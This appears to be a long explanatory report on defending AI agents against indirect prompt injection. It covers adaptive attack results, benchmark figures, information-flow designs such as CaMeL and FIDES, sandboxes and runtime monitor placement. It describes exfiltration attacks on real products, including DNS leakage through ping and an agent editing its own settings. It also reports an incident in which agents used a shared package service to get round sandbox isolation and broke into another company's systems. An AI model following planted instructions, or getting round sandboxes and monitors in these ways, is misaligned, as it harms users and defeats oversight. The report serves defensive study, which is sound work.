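| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate, fixed attack | Attack success rate, adaptive search |
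|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% |

The two prompting defences made almost no difference. Meta SecAlign's published attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ outside AgentDojo by checking whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase, and the defence failed in every case.

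They see a parallel with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks against the model while it is still learning has worked there, but only against the type of attack used in training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

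PIGuard did best of the filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it running. Prompt Guard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the detectors' small gains would remain after tuning to an acceptable false alarm rate. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

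Attackers also got past the defences that rely on hidden signals. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, because some of its texts happened to work only in the real run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the design. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model learned to write texts that changed the task while the second model still returned its key.

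GPT-5 Mini shows that a model can resist a fixed attack and still be vulnerable to an adaptive one. AgentDojo's template never worked on it, even with no defence in place, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. It was still harder to attack than the other models. Successful searches took a median of 58 tries, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and spotlighting lowered the success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken it too, but they did not test this.

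People as a group did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favors the people because it compares one run of the search with what could be hundreds of participants. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

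The study has other limits. It tested the 12 defences on different benchmarks, so their rates can't be used to rank them. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, rather than against planted emails. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, but they also combined Meta SecAlign with each of the filters and with MELON. The best combination, Meta SecAlign with PIGuard, still failed in 64% of scenarios.

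The attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to an inbox would lack. When attacking a detector, the search saw its confidence score after each try, whereas a real attacker may learn only that no reply came. Nasr and colleagues chose these generous conditions because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Someone who runs an email assistant also cares about that effort. In one competition scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the success rate of submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is a large improvement if an attacker gets one try, but a much smaller one if the attacker can send hundreds of emails.

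### How small chances add up

When $k$ independent attempts each succeed with probability $p$, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. Over 100 attempts, this is 63% if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 9.5% if each has a 0.1% chance. To keep the overall probability below 1% over 100 attempts, a defence has to limit the success rate of each attempt to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, and measured rates for Claude models rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026)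 gives figures for the two later models, also on a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column is the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
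| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 10% in one scenario out of ten and never succeeds in the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken about 10% of the scenarios, not the 63% that the formula predicts. Any such variation lowers the average below the formula's prediction, because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises less and less steeply as $p$ grows. So even when the average is 10%, a persistent attacker can almost always succeed in a few scenarios. Repeating essentially the same attack also adds less than the formula assumes.

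Attackers who learn from their failures make better attempts later. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, moving from single prompts to conversations raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three of Amazon's models, however, were more vulnerable to single prompts. These attackers talked to the models directly, whereas someone who plants text in an email gets less feedback. Still, the models ranked differently in the two tests, which is a reason not to choose one by its single-prompt score.

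An attacker can also try many targets once each instead of one target many times. If someone sends a message to each of 10,000 assistants and 0.2% of such messages work, the expected number of successes is 20. Dependence between the outcomes doesn't change that number, only how the successes cluster. If all the assistants use the same model and similar instructions, one message might work on a large share of them and another on none.

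### What newer models have changed

Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and the main model developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, with scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts worked. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

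Opus 4.5's rate was about nine times as high on the Gray Swan benchmark in the table above as in the competition. The benchmark used attacks The Decoder calls "very strong". Competition entries include beginners' attempts and wild guesses, so a low average there is weak evidence of how well a model resists the best attackers.

Developers now report results on attacks selected from the arena. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers more developers. It combines realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's analysts had discovered. Only GPT-5.6 Sol has a figure in all three columns below.

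| Model | Gray Swan attacks, as reported for Opus 5, 15 attempts | Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's card, 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |

The newer model did better than its predecessor in every comparison. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about three from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra on the Gray Swan attacks, and by a factor of more than four from Sol to Astra on FrontierBreach. PromptArmor's result matters because the other two come from developers' reports on their own models, although PromptArmor, as a security company, has its own interest in showing that agents are vulnerable.

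The columns do not support a ranking across developers. Sol's rate depends on the test, and Opus 5 did worse against five attempts on FrontierBreach than against 15 with Gray Swan's attacks. The margins of error on FrontierBreach are also wide, at about four percentage points either way for Opus 5 and Astra, so the order of those two could easily be due to chance.

Progress hasn't been steady, either. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's own robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, and that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding.

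OpenAI's Gray Swan figure for Astra is based on 1,810 attacks from arena rounds held in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, before Astra's release in September. These are strong attacks written by people, but nobody adapted them to Astra, which is an important weakness given the 2025 study. He and Zharmagambetov say that the organisers share attack data with the developers of the models concerned. This helps security, but a later model may have been trained on attacks similar to those in the test. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is therefore good evidence of resistance to known kinds of attack, but weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who target Astra specifically.

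OpenAI also tests and trains its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns from their responses. In these tests, the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the figures for Sol count attempts across OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use. Even at Astra's 0.21% failure rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. A model also probably resists the attacker it trained with better than it would resist others.

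Anthropic's browser tests suggest progress against attackers who adapt, but they don't show how much of it came from the model. VentureBeat reports that an attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, with no safeguards on. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That result is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may explain part of the drop. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and they cover only browser use. The setting can matter more than the safeguards. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

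A commissioned test in which no attack succeeds can also be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes such a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. An outside researcher then achieved a success rate of roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample. That sample is too small to estimate how often such an attack would work in practice, but it shows that the tested scenarios missed a reliable attack.

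Attackers are also improving. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found people more effective than automated search. By July 2026, GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red is not available to outsiders, but models that anyone can use are also getting better at these attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares several models as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, all with the same stored strategies and no view of the target's reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and Argon was better than weaker models at wording its attacks to avoid arousing suspicion. A defence that holds against this year's attackers may therefore need retesting next year, even if the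 agent has not changed.

Many agents run on cheaper models, which are still less resistant to attack than the leading ones. *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark of 19 mostly small or older models, reports that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise on average, with 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 8.4%, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. On FrontierBreach, the attack success rate averaged 34.9% over the original 21 models and was 91.4% for Grok 4.5. A company that chooses a cheaper model for its email assistant may be giving up most of the protection that the newest system cards describe.

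Nearly all of these figures come from tests of models in simulated settings, without the full set of tools and safeguards in a finished product. Gray Swan has begun a three-week public contest, sponsored by several developers, that offers large prizes for indirect prompt injections against production agents. Participants will attack the same combination of model, tools and safeguards that customers use.

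## Which attacks can a system's design rule out before it runs?

Even the leading models still follow some planted instructions, so many security engineers try to limit what a model can do when it follows one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this approach with an operating system, which treats the programs it runs as untrusted. A program must request access to each file and network connection, and the operating system grants or refuses the request under rules the program cannot change.

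Such rules do not depend on how an attacker fooled the model, so *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permission limits by inserting the attacker's tool call directly instead of trying to trick the model into making it. The inserted call comes right after the model's first legitimate call, as if an injection had fully succeeded.

### Permissions and sandboxes

The simplest limit is to remove a tool, for example by letting the assistant draft emails but not send them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version, the action selector. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text planted in those results can't influence it. This suits a customer service agent that only has to return a link to an order or a settings page, but an email assistant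 built this way would be of little use because the model couldn't read mail.

Most agents have to keep some powerful tools, so least privilege depends on the details of each permission. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to require human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which checks whether another machine is reachable. Ping first looks up the machine's address, and a researcher showed that this lookup could carry secrets to an attacker. Another coding agent, Devin, had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet, but the tool could expose any server the agent started, including one that offered the agent's entire file system. Beurer-Kellner's team similarly warns that a file assistant allowed only to find and move files could still move private files to a public network drive.

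A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can reach only the files and network connections that its operators choose. It works only if the agent has no way round it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which the sandboxes blocked direct internet connections but let agents use a shared service for downloading software packages. That service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and agents in supposedly separate sandboxes used it to exchange messages. The agents then broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, although no outside attacker was directing them.

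The sandboxes lacked complete mediation, the property that every request crossing the boundary must be checked, including requests that another service makes for the agent. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose putting this check in the network. Each agent's traffic would pass through a separate program that blocks any destination not explicitly approved, and the agent could not access the program's rules. This is a reference design, so it doesn't show how well such a system would work in practice.

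### Private data, hostile text and a way out

Some permissions are harmless alone but dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to find private data and send it to the attacker. The email assistant almost inevitably has all three, because its job is to read and send email.

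Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. A research agent that browses the web but cannot open the mailbox has no private data to send. An assistant that reads the mailbox can't leak what it finds there if engineers have closed every channel for sending data out.

Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, extends the idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. Including changes in the rule matters for an email assistant, because an attacker who gets it to delete an important message does harm without taking any data.

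A company could check its agents against both rules in an afternoon. But the rules exclude an assistant that many people want, one that reads email from outsiders, has access to the user's private information and sends replies without supervision. More elaborate designs are meant to keep all three abilities while preventing hostile text from controlling how the agent combines them.

### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

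Beurer-Kellner's team starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One way to follow this principle is plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to her boss. Before opening the calendar, the agent commits to reading today's entries and then sending an email to the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still change the email's contents, because the agent writes the body after reading the entries.

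Using a separate model to read each file limits the damage further. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, the system can accept only a yes or no from each model about whether its file is an invoice. Ordinary software then collects the files marked yes. A hostile file can only cause itself to be wrongly marked as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a fake one.

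Yes-or-no answers are too limited for most tasks. The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows free text but keeps it away from the model that makes decisions. This privileged model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

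### How CaMeL handles a request

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines the dual LLM pattern with information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and gives a short example, adapted here to email. Suppose the user says, "Find Bob's address in my mail and tell him the meeting is at 3pm."

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python:

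```
messages = read_inbox()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the messages. It labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model searches the messages and returns an address in the required format. A planted message may trick it into returning the attacker's address. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable and labels it as derived from the inbox.
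4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. This is a short function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

If the policy allows only recipients from the user or the address book, the interpreter blocks the message. It would block the message even if the quarantined model had found Bob's real address, because a real address from the inbox has the same label as a forged one. If the user had typed Bob's address into the request, the message would go out.

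Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, and the policies protect the data those actions use. Garby tested CaMeL with and without policies and found that separation alone is not enough. With MiMo-v2.5 and no policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded, but none did with the checks on.

Without policies, the separation itself also failed in two cases where the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file specified, which let the file's author control the agent's actions.

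### Labels and what they guarantee

Microsoft's FIDES takes a similar approach but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If $z$ combines $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both may read $z$:

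$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one email, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Carl.

Two kinds of policy use these labels. The integrity policy allows the agent to take a consequential action only if it chose that action using trusted data. The confidentiality policy allows it to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. An engineer can require either or both for a given tool. The confidentiality policy alone would still let an injection trigger an email, but only to people permitted to read its contents.

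FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as the dual LLM pattern does. The planning model may open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can no longer take most consequential actions. It can also ask a quarantined model a question that has only a few possible answers. If the user wants a calendar event created when any recent email asks for a meeting, for example, the planning model needs only a yes or no to choose its next step. The quarantined model can then extract the details into a variable without showing them to the planning model. A policy can permit action on the yes or no because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a single bit, although the attacker could still give the event a false time or place.

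Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the user's data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, whose public parts are identical and whose secrets may differ. Let $g$ be the combined effect on the stored data of one particular sequence of steps. The property requires the public parts to remain identical afterwards:

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

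So no sequence of steps copies a secret into a public place, but the choice of sequence can still reveal secret information. If an assistant emails a caterer only when the user's private calendar contains a board dinner, the caterer can infer the dinner from getting an email, whatever it says. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every outward action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa's team considers too restrictive. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

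The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, the policies match what the user wants, and the enforcement software has no relevant bugs. The user, the tools and the tool descriptions must also be trustworthy. Tools from outside suppliers and their descriptions may not be, and neither CaMeL nor FIDES is designed to stop attacks like those Sakib's team placed in tool descriptions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded even with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reading the logs. Their reasons for excluding attacks include that the policy permits the resulting actions. This is reasonable for testing whether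 the software enforces its policy, but a user might still object to some of the permitted actions.

The researchers also labelled a data field as untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has to label its data without seeing the attacks. The zero result therefore confirms that the enforcement worked, not that anyone would correctly label the data in a real mailbox.

### Eleven attacks on real products

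*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines whether design rules like these would have prevented eleven attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. For each attack, the paper identifies which of five established security principles the product had violated. Its case descriptions include three violations missing from its summary table, so the table below gives both counts.

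| Principle | Attacks, by the paper's summary | Attacks, including the case descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protection of security software and settings from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 2 |

All eleven attacks involved a broken information flow, and more than half involved excess privilege. The first figure is not very surprising, because nearly every indirect prompt injection works by letting untrusted text influence an action or by sending private data to the wrong place, and the information-flow principle covers both. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the attacks come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The counts show what these attacks have in common, but not what share of all attacks the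 principles would stop.

Designers could have prevented some of these attacks much more easily than others. Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so an attacker could get it to add commands to the list it ran without asking. Making the file read-only for the agent prevents this. ChatGPT's browsing agent, Operator, was much harder to protect. A GitHub page led it to copy personal details from the user's logged-in account on another site and paste them into the attacker's page. Asking the user to confirm every page visit would be tiresome and unreliable, and the paper calls suitable information-flow controls for such a model an open problem. With Copilot, an attacker hid private data in a link, which is hard to prevent because no one can list all the safe web addresses in advance.

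### What the guarantees leave open

An attacker can still put false information into an action that the policy permits. When an assistant answers an outsider's email, the quarantined model drafts the reply after reading that person's message, so the message can influence the reply. Beurer-Kellner's team warns that a draft could also contain secrets in invisible characters, if the quarantined model had access to any. Confidentiality labels can stop the secrets from leaving, but they can't be used to check whether the reply is true.

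Garby points out that four independent designs leave much the same cases unsolved. In one such case, the user tells the agent to pay whatever a document directs it to pay. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case because the user has given the document's author control over the payment. That is a fair description of what CaMeL promises, but people do ask assistants to pay bills. A label shows where an invoice came from but not whether it is genuine, as with the indistinguishable emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem.

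Someone also has to write the policies. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas an agent's needs change with every request. An interpreter can't enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". A language model could write a new policy for each task, but the guarantee would then depend on how well that model understood the user. Tran and colleagues concede that fixed rules can keep an agent from contacting unapproved recipients but can't stop it from telling an approved one too much. In their example, a restaurant-booking service receives medical information that is appropriate in a health application. They would add checks that consider context, which are much harder to guarantee.

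Labels also tend to spread. Nobody can yet reliably trace which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so it is safest to give the output the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, nearly all the data may be labeled untrusted and off limits to most recipients. Hiding results from the planning model in variables delays this, but only until the model has to read them.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring a security agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program against such rules before it makes its first tool call. If a possible run of the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that run as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops to keep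 the analysis finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

Blocking a request can still leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a plan in which the quarantined model reads private notes and the monitor blocks the resulting request. An attacker can learn about the notes by seeing the blocked request's arguments, but not by seeing only which tool the monitor refused. Engineers therefore have to consider who can read the error messages and logs, as well as which actions the monitor allows.

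When a policy blocks an action the user wants, the system usually asks the user to approve it. People who see too many of these requests start approving them without reading, and an attacker may then need only one careless click. Vendors also face commercial pressure to ask less often. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several subscription plans. In this mode, a model assesses the agent's actions, which saves the user trouble but reintroduces a model that an attacker can try to fool.

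### The cost in lost tasks

The main objection to isolation is that it blocks legitimate work. An assistant told to answer anything urgent can't know which replies to write until it has read the mail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer and acknowledges that the pattern has no solution when the untrusted data itself specifies the required steps. The privileged model would have to read that data, which the design forbids.

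Costa and colleagues measured the loss with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. They also sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by whether the correct steps depend on what the agent reads:

| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Completed, no policies | Completed, ordinary agent with policies | Completed, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
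| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with policies completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without policies. With policies, the ordinary agent was just as secure in the attack test but completed only 42%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the policies. It did not help in the travel setting, where the policies did not reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, because many travel tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text as long as nothing confidential leaves. GPT-4o also often struggled with FIDES's variables there.

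Some of the loss is intentional. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other failures come from model mistakes, such as confusing variable names or making an unnecessary call that brings in untrusted data. Better models make fewer of these mistakes. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

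*AgentSys* (2026) reports an even larger loss with CaMeL. In its AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of tasks when there was no attack, less than half as many as an undefended agent. The loss would probably be smaller with a current model, because GPT-4o-mini is small and fairly old, and CaMeL requires its planner to write a correct program before seeing any results.

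CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its tools are poorly documented. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's planner needs that structure in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add the format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks. This is a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

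Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply more generally. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. For an email and calendar assistant, they think it "very unlikely" that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. The table partly supports them, since actions depend on what the agent reads in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, though they do in over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. But the benchmark's designers wrote the office tasks, and real users may give less specific instructions.

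Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It requires the protected agent to finish without any help, while the unprotected one takes every action without asking. In practice, many products make the user approve consequential actions, partly because of prompt injection. A fairer comparison would count how often each agent has to ask. The researchers, several of whom also built FIDES, did this on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The approvals are totals over all the tasks that each agent completed:

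| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a policy fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES. It gives the planning model the policies, so the model can look for a plan that satisfies them before an action is refused. It also requires the model to justify opening a variable and to list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. The enforcement software is unchanged, so a planning mistake may cause a task to fail or lead to an extra question, but it can't break the guarantee.

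This is a good argument when users would otherwise have to approve every action. It is weaker for products that have stopped asking for approval, because their users will notice the lost tasks but no reduction in approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that users would stop every harmful action they are asked about. If tired users approve some of them, the agent that asks less often has a further advantage, as long as its policies are right.

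On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia stopped every attack without needing any approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, which was often confused by planted instructions. So isolation doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, but this test was easy for it because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither task requires the planner to read what other people have written.

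Other designs accept a small risk to complete more tasks. *AgentSys* reports that attacks on its design succeeded 0.78% of the time. When it was not under attack, the design completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent and far more than CaMeL in the same tests. However, the attack success rate may rise once attackers adapt to the design. Garby reports near-perfect security with no loss in task completion for Randori, another information-flow design. If other researchers can reproduce this result, especially on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads, the objection that such defenses reduce task completion will be much weaker.

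For those tasks, Prudentia lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted text, which the agent then treats as trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls, and the agent will carry out all ten items. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the agent will carry that out too, and no policy that checks only for trusted data will stop it.

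## How does runtime monitoring of an agent work, and what can it not enforce?

An item that an attacker adds to a to-do list can get past both the user and the policy, but a monitor may still catch it while the agent is working. Whether it is caught depends on where engineers place the monitor, because different facts are available at each stage of a session.

### Five points in one session

Consider again the planted message that tells the email assistant to find a security code in the inbox and mail it to a stranger.

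A detector can scan the full text of incoming messages before the model reads them, and withholding a bad message prevents everything that would follow from it. But the model hasn't acted yet, so the detector can't tell whether the model would obey the message. It also can't tell a forged approval from a real one with the same wording. If it handles only text, it misses instructions hidden in images.

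Many models write out reasoning before they act. If that reasoning includes a plan to look up the code because a message asked for it, a monitor can stop the session before the assistant makes any calls. The reasoning may also show why the agent is about to act, which the call alone doesn't. However, it may leave out what drives the model's choice, and a monitor can't tell from the text whether it does. Reasoning may also become less useful to monitors as models change. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

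The agent then makes two tool calls, one to search the inbox and one to send the email. The second call contains the recipient and the body in a fixed format, so ordinary software can inspect it and refuse it before it does any harm. The software can't see why the agent made the call or what the tool does internally after accepting it. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for monitoring products, puts the main check at the tool call. He divides an attack into injection, hijacking, execution and impact, and argues that the only reliable place to step in is between hijacking and execution, because hijacking happens inside a model that nobody can inspect well and the impact falls on systems outside the monitor's control.

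The operating system handles the call's lower-level steps, such as opening files, starting programs and connecting to network addresses. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can refuse any of these steps, but it does not recognize emails. The message to the stranger travels over an encrypted connection to the same mail server as every legitimate reply, so the two look much alike to the monitor. Kernel monitoring is more useful when an agent with a code shell contacts an attacker's machine directly, because that machine's address may be on a blocklist.

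Finally, the message appears in the sent folder, which is good evidence of what happened but comes too late to prevent it. Sending the code can't be undone, unlike deleting a file, which can be undone if the system kept a copy.

### Where a company can put a monitor

Companies often can't choose freely among these points, because they may not control the agent's code or the computer it runs on. Errico compares four arrangements:

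| Where the monitor runs | What it can inspect | What it misses | Resistance to bypass, in Errico's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway between agent and tools | Calls through the gateway, with their arguments and results | Direct web requests, local files, shell commands and the agent's reasoning | High |
| Inside the agent's own software | The user's request, the conversation, memory, tool calls and any exposed reasoning | Calls through code that nobody has connected to the monitor | Medium |
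| The operating system's kernel | File, program and network operations | The purpose of an action, the user's request and encrypted content | Very high |
| A hook provided by the agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor passes on | Whatever the vendor leaves out | Depends on the vendor |

The monitor inside the agent's software has the most information and the kernel monitor has the least, but the kernel monitor is harder to bypass. Errico therefore recommends combining them, with the kernel monitor as a backup that enforces a few simple prohibitions. The vendor's hook is the main option for a company that uses an agent hosted by someone else, but the company must trust the vendor to call it every time. This is reasonable engineering judgment, but AARM is a specification, so the ratings do not come from tests of working systems.

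### Written rules

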